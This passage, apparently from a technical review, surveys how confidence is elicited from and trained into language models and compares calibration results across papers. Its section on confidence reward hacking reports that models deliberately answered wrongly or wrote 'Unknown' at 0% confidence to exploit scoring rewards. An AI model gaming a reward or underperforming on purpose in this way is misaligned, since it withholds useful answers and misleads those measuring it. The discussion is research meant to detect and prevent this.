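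Unusual scales weakened the preference for round numbers without removing it. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of ratings were still multiples of 5. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave ratings clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept their ratings near the top rather than spreading them over the range.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They measured how fully each model's ratings captured the information available to it, with 1 as the ideal. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on the 0–20 scale and 0.92 on the usual one, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.89 and 0.82. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst.

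However, some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini was right on 78% of all its answers and 79% of those it rated 100, so a rating of 100 barely helped predict whether an answer was correct. Out of 1,000 answers with these proportions, 684 would be rated 100 (540 right and 144 wrong) and 316 would be rated lower (240 right and 76 wrong). Even if the lower ratings ranked those 316 answers perfectly, the AUROC would be about 0.57, but the paper reports 0.79. Averaging over three datasets could explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it. The 0–20 scale is easy to try, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for crowding.

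### Words, lists of candidates and several prompts

Asking for a phrase such as "almost certain" takes the same resources and model access as asking for a percentage. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared a ten-step labelled scale with a 0–100 scale on questions from MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. It tested four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 for the labelled scale and from 0.51 to 0.68 for the numerical scale, so words were no better overall. They did help in one extreme case, where Gemma 4 rated over 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers at 100. This made the numbers useless, but its labelled ratings still varied.

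Another option, used by Tian and colleagues in 2023, is to ask for several candidate answers in one reply, each with a probability. Listing alternatives might stop a model from putting all its confidence in its first answer, but the results are mixed. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for five candidates on GSM8K. Compared with a direct request, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, but it worsened the ECE from 0.22 to 0.30 and lowered accuracy from 76% to 59%. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the list improved both ECE and accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53% to 7%, possibly because listing five answers leaves little room to work through the problem. The method is therefore riskier for mathematics than for trivia.

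Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) also object, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, that a model shown all the candidates together can make their probabilities add up to 1 by simple arithmetic. A total of 1 is therefore not evidence that the model has weighed the candidates well.

Xu and colleagues' method, DirEAG, gives a model the same question under five prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. It uses solved questions to estimate how much each prompt inflates or deflates the confidence ratings and how much weight to give it. It then adds up the evidence for each candidate answer and reserves some probability in case every candidate is wrong. Suppose three prompts produce the answer 48 and two produce 52. A simple vote would give 48 a probability of 0.6, but if all five ratings were low, DirEAG would give it less.

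For Qwen2.5-7B, DirEAG reduced the ECE from 0.22 to 0.03 on GSM8K and from 0.59 to 0.06 on GSM-Hard, a harder version of the same benchmark. Much of the improvement in discrimination came from asking more than once, since a plain average of the five ratings had an AUROC of 0.85 on GSM8K, compared with 0.86 for DirEAG. The fitted corrections mainly improved calibration.

### Token probabilities

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and it takes one extra run to get. The model doesn't have to state a number, so it can't favor round ones, but the values can still cluster near 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found so many values close to 1 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA that any threshold that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted about 24% of the wrong ones.

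Getting the probability of the answer's own tokens requires no extra work when the interface returns it. In Kumaran's test of the four models without reasoning, the probability of the chosen option letter had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, higher than either kind of stated rating. Kumaran also fitted a statistical model that predicted correctness from all three measures. The token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what this statistical model explained, while the stated ratings typically added about 2%.

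This advantage disappears when a model reasons first. Kumaran had token probabilities for seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and the stated ratings discriminated better in four of them. This is probably because the probability of the final letter is conditional on the reasoning, so it leaves out most of the earlier uncertainty.

Reading a model's beliefs from how it continues a text is also risky. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave open models sentences such as "The die lands on face" and measured the probabilities of the possible next numbers. They called this distribution the model's revealed belief, although it comes from a completion rather than a choice. They compared it with the model's stated answer to a multiple-choice question about the odds. For a single fair die, the stated answers were almost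 always right, but the completions favoured the first face. When the text said that "Left" and "Right" were equally likely, Llama 3 70B strongly favoured "Left". Putting "Right" first did not produce an equally strong preference for "Right".

One explanation is that a completion predicts what a writer would put next, and writers do not choose die rolls at random. Xiao and colleagues likewise found in a coin-flip experiment that a model can recognise the right odds without reproducing them. But stated answers can also be worse than completions. When the text said that the result was even and greater than 2, ten of the eleven models in Mondal and colleagues' results stated the wrong odds at least 95% of the time, although their completions put almost no probability on the excluded numbers. These models date from May 2024, so newer ones may make fewer errors of both kinds, but a researcher still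 has to decide whether to measure what a model can calculate or what it will write.

### Agreement across samples

Agreement is the fraction of sampled answers that have the same meaning as the main answer. Measuring it requires only the model's text output but takes perhaps ten runs. Grouping answers by meaning is easy for numbers but harder for sentences. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a small natural language inference model, which predicts whether one statement implies or contradicts another.

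Agreement between samples works well when a model's errors vary from run to run. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, Xu and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.02 with five samples. On GSM-Hard, where the model more often repeated the same mistake, the ECE was 0.21. More samples cannot fix a repeated mistake. Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples to 100 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and saw almost no improvement.

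Since sampling takes a lot of compute, researchers have tried to train models to state the probabilities that sampling would give. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a preregistered test from April 2026. Before training, the probabilities that Gemma 3 4B stated were nearly all at the top of the scale and had an AUROC of 0.55 on TriviaQA. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted the correct ones and converted the counts into target probabilities, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers.

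The attempt failed. The AUROC fell to 0.51, and the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 50%. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model had little to learn except to write 95%.

In a second attempt, outside the registered plan, the researcher trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.50, so the improvement did not come from learning a format. But the model now almost always gave 5% or 95%. Answers it rated at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it rated at 5% were right 22% of the time, so the ratings sorted answers fairly well but were far too extreme. Accuracy again fell to 50%. Training with a proper scoring rule instead rewards probabilities that fit the outcomes.

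The same paper gives an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, but this figure uses the number of *correct* samples, which requires the answer key. A user without the key sees only how often the samples agree, so the figure does not show that agreement is a near-perfect guide to the truth.

### Normalising against distractors

A model that knows little about a subject may accept whatever claim it is shown. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's example, a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a fresh context, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, and they correct for it by having the model write its own distractors, which are plausible alternatives to its answer. The model rates each claim separately, and the method divides the rating of the main answer by the total:

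normalised probability = f(c₀) / β

β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × w(c))

Here f(c₀) is the model's rating of its answer, f(c) is its rating of a distractor, and w(c) is a weight from 0 to 1. If a third birth year gets 30% and all the weights are 1, β is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the probability for 1980 falls to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If the ratings add up to less than 1, β stays at 1 and the model's rating of its answer is left unchanged, because the right year may be missing from the list.

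A natural language inference model sets the weights. It gives less weight to a distractor that repeats another one or could be true alongside the main answer. Without these weights, the ECE for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

The full method, DINCO, averages the normalised probability with the agreement across samples. The two contain different information. Among ten candidate answers per question, the one Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO with other methods, allowing ten samples or distractors in total for the methods that use them. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC:

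| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
| List of candidates | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.535 / 0.566 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.263 / 0.800 | 0.098 / 0.773 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| P(True) normalised against distractors | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.105 / 0.662 |
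| DINCO | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |
| DINCO with text only | not tested | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

DINCO most clearly improves calibration, and it does so without needing questions with known answers. It less consistently improves discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers at least as well as DINCO did, with a fraction of the computation. Users who can see only the model's text must choose between DINCO, which is better calibrated, and agreement, which discriminates better. For Qwen3-8B, DINCO also needs 32% more computation than agreement.

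### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model answers a question. The researcher collects activations on questions with known answers and trains the probe, usually a logistic regression, to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This requires access to the model's weights and enough questions with known answers, but the trained probe adds almost no computation to each answer.

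A model's activations can contain much more information about its accuracy than its stated probabilities do. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compared several confidence measures on Gemma 3 4B's answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, before training the model further. The AUROC was 0.55 for the stated probability, 0.70 for the spread of the first token's probabilities, 0.81 for a probe on the last layer, and 0.84 for a probe on a middle layer.

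The gap was much smaller in Kumaran's test of Gemma 4 31B on multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA. A probe trained to predict correctness had an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as a combination of the model's token probability and its two stated ratings. The simple probe therefore found little in the model's internal activity that the outputs did not already provide. Activations at the same point predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer much more accurately than they predicted whether the answer was correct.

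*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, August 2026) compared a probe with stated confidence in five small Qwen and Llama variants, using arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, the researchers secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. The probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and it also recognised kinds of error absent from its training data. The models' answers gave no such warning. When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always chose one end of the scale or the other, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

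The same probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the corruption would spoil the final answer (AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53). This does not show that probes cannot predict wrong answers, because Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption, and every problem in this second test was corrupted. They also counted an answer as spoiled only if the model had solved the clean version. The four standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most of the answers counted as "not spoiled" were probably wrong too. A probe trained on right and wrong final answers might do better. This probe can usefully warn that an earlier step looks wrong, but it doesn't give a probability that the final answer is right.

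### Pairwise questions

People often find it easier to say which of two things is heavier than to guess the weight of either. Shrivastava and colleagues apply this idea to confidence. They have the model answer every question in a set, then show it two of the questions with its answers and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly. The model compares each question with several others chosen at random.

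The results may conflict or even go in circles, so the researchers use methods designed for ranking players in games. One of these, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each question a positive score s and assumes that:

P(the model picks question i over question j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

It then finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons. If one question has a score of 3 and another a score of 1, the model should pick the first over the second 75% of the time. This 75% is not the probability that either answer is right.

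Shrivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on 14 multiple-choice datasets. They ranked the answers by confidence, calculated accuracy as they kept more of the list, and averaged the results. This average was 3.5 percentage points higher with pairwise questions than with a direct request, and 1.7 points higher than with repeated sampling of answers and ratings. Llama gained most, from 76.2% with a direct request to 82.3% with pairwise questions. Claude did very slightly better with repeated sampling than with pairwise questions, as did Llama and GPT-4o on TruthfulQA and on one set of commonsense questions.

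GPT-4o's average fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when it had to say which of two questions was harder without seeing the answers. Written reasoning before each comparison did not help. All five models are now old, and the advantage may be smaller for models that state more varied probabilities.

The method's biggest limitation is that it only ranks a model's answers by confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly, its least confident answer still gets 0, even though it may well be right. Turning the scores into calibrated probabilities would require questions with known answers and a method such as Platt scaling.

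### Why the results conflict

Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities can be better calibrated than token probabilities. This seems to contradict Kumaran's results, but Kumaran was writing about discrimination, which explains part of the conflict. RLHF can distort the scale of token probabilities while leaving much of their order intact, and Kumaran corrected the scale using questions with known answers. Calibration results also vary between models, so a rule based on one family of models may fail on another. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's main tests of six models, the probability of the answer's tokens had a much lower ECE than a list of candidates with stated probabilities for four models, about the same ECE for Gemma 3 4B, and a higher ECE for Llama 3.2 3B.

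The questions also affect the results. Kumaran found AUROCs of at most 0.68 for stated numbers in models without reasoning, while Dai and Wang report 0.74 to 0.88. Apart from the problem with Dai and Wang's figures, the two studies differ in difficulty. Models answered 29% to 65% of Kumaran's questions correctly, compared with 68% to 81% of Dai and Wang's. Telling very easy questions from very hard ones is easier than ranking questions that are all difficult. Kumaran also asked for the rating in a separate step, whereas Dai and Wang asked for the answer and the rating together.

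Some methods change the answers as well as the probabilities. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, listing candidates and measuring agreement across samples had nearly the same AUROC (0.86 and 0.85), but listing gave the right answer 59% of the time and sampling 93%. Comparing only AUROC would miss this more important difference in accuracy. A fairer test applies every method to the same fixed answers, as Kumaran did. Someone with a few hundred solved questions of the kind they care about can run such a test, and its results will be a better guide than a published ranking for other models and questions.

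The table shows where each method is most likely to be useful. The number of runs excludes the one that produces the original answer, unless the method produces the answer and the probability together.

| Method | Access | Runs per question | Solved questions needed | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a percentage | Text | 1 in total | No, but recalibration helps | Forecasts, task success and quick checks |
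| Verbal categories | Text | 1 in total | Only to attach measured frequencies to phrases | Readers who prefer words, or models that always write 100 |
| List of candidates | Text | 1 in total | No | Short factual questions with several plausible answers |
| Several prompts combined (DirEAG) | Text | 5 in total | Yes | Calibrated probabilities for numerical answers |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1 extra | No, but recalibration helps | Judging a proposed answer from any source |
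| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None extra | No, but recalibration helps | Ranking short or multiple-choice answers from models that do not reason first |
| Agreement across samples | Text | 5 to 10 or more | No | Ranking answers when only text is available |
| Normalising against distractors (DINCO) | Token probabilities work best; text is possible | At least 10 | No | Calibrated probabilities when no solved questions exist |
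| Probe | Weights | None extra after training | Yes | Monitoring many similar answers, or detecting a specific kind of error |
| Pairwise questions | Text | 5 to 15 extra | Only to turn scores into probabilities | Choosing which answers in a batch to check first |

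## Scoring rules that reward a truthful probability

Asking for a probability does not in itself reward an accurate answer. A scoring rule adds a reward by giving points based on the reported probability and what turns out to be true. Under some rules, forecasters can expect a higher score if they exaggerate, while under others they get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Researchers use scoring rules with language models both in prompts, where the model is shown its scores, and in training, where the scores are used to update its weights.

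### Proper and improper rules

Let p be a forecaster's credence that a claim is true, and let c be the probability it reports. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than c = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

Under the Brier rule, the penalty is (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. The expected penalty is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

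The last term does not depend on the report. The other term, (c − p)², is 0 when c = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier rule is strictly proper. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln c if the claim is true and ln(1 − c) if it is false. These scores are never positive, and higher is better. The expected score and its slope are:

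E = p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

dE/dc = p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c) / (c(1 − c))

The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the expected score peaks at c = p. The logarithmic rule is therefore also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier rule. Reporting 99% for a false claim incurs a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.99%, the penalties are 1.00 and 9.2, and the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

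A linear rule looks just as reasonable. Suppose a question has k options, and a right answer earns c − 1/k while a wrong one loses the same amount. The expected score is:

p(c − 1/k) − (1 − p)(c − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/k)

The linear rule is not proper, because its expected score is a straight line in the reported probability c. The line slopes upwards if the credence p is above 0.5 and downwards if p is below 0.5, so the best report is always the highest or the lowest allowed. With four options and a credence of 0.65, for example, an honest report has an expected score of 0.12, while a report of 0.99 has 0.22.

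These calculations all assume that the forecaster values every point equally, which is false if its utility is not linear in points.

### Scored games in a prompt

Putting a scoring rule in a prompt does not change a model's weights. The proofs that truthful reporting is optimal apply to a forecaster that picks the report with the best expected score, and a model given the rule in a prompt may not choose its report that way.

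Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had four models play a game based on the logarithmic rule. Each model answered 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and gave a confidence between 25% and 99%. The scores were:

right answer: 30 × log₂(4c)

wrong answer: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3)

A stated confidence of 25% scores 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. A model that is right 65% of the time would gain about 15 points per question on average by saying 65%, but lose about 27 by saying 99%.

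Fang and colleagues then placed a record of the game before each new question and told the model to think step by step. On questions from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, the average ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Reasoning alone reduced it to 0.17, and the game alone reduced it only to 0.28. Most of the improvement therefore came from reasoning, which also raised accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved 13% of the GSM8K problems without the instruction to reason and 85% with it. Adding the game to the reasoning improved calibration slightly but not discrimination (the average AUROC was 0.69 without the game and 0.68 with it).

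Fang and colleagues also ran the game with the linear rule described above, which they mistakenly call strictly proper. Under that rule, a model that is right 65% of the time would earn the most by always saying 99%. Average ECE was only 0.011 lower with the logarithmic rule than with the linear one, a difference within the variation between runs. They conclude that users can pick whichever proper rule is convenient. But they compared a proper rule with an improper one, so the small difference suggests that the incentive to report truthfully contributed little to calibration.

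A simpler explanation is that the model follows advice in the record of the game and ignores the points. After each round, the record lists the correct answer, the model's accuracy so far and its average confidence, often followed by "You are currently overconfident" and then an instruction to adjust. Fang and colleagues did not test the effect of the rule itself, which would require either a record that shows the scores without the advice or a prompt that states the rule without any game.

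### Why rewarding right answers is not enough

In training, the score affects how the model behaves later. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does not correct overconfidence. A wild guess also has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", which gets 0, so training favours guessing.

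In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. After training for correctness alone, the model was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with this accuracy that stated 100% confidence every time would get exactly these values. The ECE was better than the original model's 0.53 only because accuracy had risen from 40%.

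### Adding a score for confidence

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². Using the expected penalty derived above, the expected reward is:

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The best report is c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the same reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence.

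This does not work for every proper rule. With the logarithmic score, the best expected reward is:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.2, this is 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18 = −0.30. A model could instead give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and earn 0. The reward thus encourages the model to give deliberately wrong answers to questions it would sometimes get right.

The table shows the best expected reward for an answer under five schemes, assuming the model reports its confidence truthfully. The first row is for an answer that is certain to be wrong, which the model can always give.

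| Probability that the answer is right | Correctness only | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the Brier score alone, no uncertain answer is worth giving. If the weight of the Brier score is doubled, giving up scores better than answering whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. For the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%.

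Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper rule can work if the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic rule is unbounded, so no fixed reward is large enough. Suppose a right answer earns an extra λ, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward from a truthful report then has slope λ + ln(p / (1 − p)) in p. This slope is negative for small enough p, however large λ is.

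*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) links these rewards to a quiz with penalties. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Suppose the quiz draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), and a stated confidence of c means "count my answer only if t is below c". The average score is then 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward used in RLCR. A model that overstates its confidence accepts quizzes whose penalties are too high for its chance of being right, and one that understates it refuses quizzes where answering would have raised its expected score.

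### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence.

RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, slightly below the 63.0% from training for correctness alone. Its ECE was 0.03 and its AUROC was 0.69. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would have scored about 0.24, so most of the improvement came from no longer claiming near-certainty, and less came from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

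The reward improved calibration more than the request to analyse uncertainty did. The same request lowered the ECE of the model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to just 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but this approach requires running two models.

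### Confidence reward hacking

Tan and colleagues call it confidence reward hacking when a model deliberately answers wrongly or abstains because reporting low confidence then earns a good score. They trained three small models under a range of rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath), on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question.

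| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 31% | 53% | 63% | 21% | 65% |
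| Brier–logarithmic hybrid | 32% | 33% | 61% | 19% | 64% |

The results broadly fit the theory. Training on either the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone destroyed accuracy. On the modified HotpotQA questions, doubling the Brier score reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic score, which has the higher threshold for giving up, reduced accuracy more. Some models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

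A model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence every time is useless, but it gets a perfect ECE and Brier score of 0. Anyone training a model to be calibrated therefore has to check its accuracy as well.

The theory predicts when hacking increases the reward, but not when it will happen. Doubling the Brier score eliminated correct answers on DeepMath but had almost no effect on hard BigMath problems, even though the model solved only about a third of them. The reward can reinforce the trick only after the model stumbles on it during training, and Tan and colleagues leave open what makes that likely.

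Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to 1 / ln 202, or about 0.19, prevented the problem. With this weight, a better answer earns more whenever its probability of being right is above 1/203, or about 0.5%. Restricting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 removes the remaining incentive to give a worse answer.

Rewards that encourage both accuracy and honesty can still lead models to err in different directions. The Brier penalty is symmetric, so if the true probability is 0.5, stating 0.7 is penalized as much as stating 0.3. Tan and colleagues built other strictly proper rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. A perfectly trained model would state the true probability under all of them, but training is imperfect, and models tended to err in the direction with the lower penalty.

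The hybrid reward in the last row punishes overconfidence most. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. In theory, the model has no incentive to answer wrongly, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell from 53% to 33%. Tan and colleagues overlook this case when they say that their non-hackable rewards produce largely similar accuracy to training for correctness alone. One possible cause is that the hybrid reward gives the model little incentive to improve on hard problems. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the best expected reward is 0.02, compared with 0.04 under RLCR and 0.20 for correctness alone.

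### Training confidence separately from the answer

Another way to prevent hacking is to use the score only for confidence and train the answers by other means. This makes the logarithmic rule usable. Stangel and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2025 and described it as a betting game. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

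reward = log(c) if the answer is right, log(1 − c) if it is wrong

Stangel and colleagues limited the confidence c to a range that excludes 0 and 1, then rescaled the reward to lie between −1 and 1. Compared with a lower confidence, a high confidence earns a slightly higher reward if the answer is right and a much lower one if it is wrong.

The betting reward includes nothing for correctness, so a model that used it to choose its answers would have the same reason to give up as the models in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't rely on it for accuracy. Their system diagnoses four abdominal diseases by requesting medical tests one at a time. They alternate between ordinary supervised training, which teaches the system the correct diagnosis, and training on the betting reward, which teaches it to rate its confidence in its current diagnosis from 0 to 10.

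*ConfTuner* uses the Brier rule as a training loss instead of a reward. The model first writes an answer, which the researchers mark as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). They then read the probability qᵢ that the model would state each percentage i from 0 to 100, and compute:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model would say 99% with probability 0.9 and 5% with probability 0.1. The loss is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.88, and training shifts probability towards 5%. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss is:

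Σᵢ qᵢ [(i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to p, the probability that its answer is right. The method only requires knowing whether each answer was right, so nobody has to supply a correct confidence or sample many answers to estimate one. The loss also depends on the probability the model gives to every percentage, including those it would almost never state, whereas a reinforcement learning reward depends only on the percentage the model wrote.

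Training on HotpotQA reduced ECE on that task from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B. The same loss can therefore improve calibration much more in one model than in another of similar size.

### Why confidence stays near the top of the scale

Reinforcement learning can reward a stated probability only if the model sometimes states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three open models before this kind of training. All three usually stated one of a few high values, even when their answers were wrong, and gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

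The paper shows why this habit is hard to train away. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states value i, uᵢ the expected reward for that value and J the average expected reward over all values. The training signal for value i is:

πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

A probability that the model rarely outputs gets a weak training signal, even if it is much better than the usual one. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model outputs 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 20% in the remaining one. Under the Brier rule, the signal in favour of 20% is about 0.006. If the model output each value half the time, the signal would be 0.14, about 25 times as strong.

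In the paper's test of RLCR on Qwen3-8B, the model kept using few distinct confidence values throughout training. Afterwards, its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper also reports that AUROC did not rise during training. This is hard to reconcile with its final evaluation, where AUROC on mathematics was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR. The trained model's few values therefore still seem to carry more information than before.

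The proposed solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and set a target confidence for each one:

target = 0.5 × (share of responses that are right) + 0.5 × (1 if this response is right, otherwise 0)

If 30% of the responses to a question are right, a right one gets a target of 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. The average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.3, which still matches the success rate. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers picked an equal number of responses for each target value. This should help avoid what happened in the self-consistency experiment described earlier, where the trained model almost always gave 5% or 95%. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones, so it does not learn to copy mistakes.

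CalibSFT lowered the average ECE and raised the average AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 with RLCR and from 0.17 to 0.14 with the betting reward. For the betting reward, the researchers first trained the model for correctness and then trained only its confidence, which kept the reward from damaging the answers.

### How far the gains carry over to new questions

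Training on a scoring rule uses outcomes from one kind of question, and the proofs don't guarantee good calibration on others. Damani and colleagues tested their models on new tasks, such as trivia and science questions. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated RLCR on three models trained on mathematics. The table gives the ECE in both studies for the original model, after training for correctness alone, and after RLCR.

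| Study, model and training questions | Similar questions | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.54 / 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 / 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.22 |
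| Lee and Lee: Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.63 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.53 / 0.28 |

Training for correctness alone made calibration worse on new kinds of questions in every row. RLCR reduced calibration error to between 0.20 and 0.28, well below the original models' values but still large.

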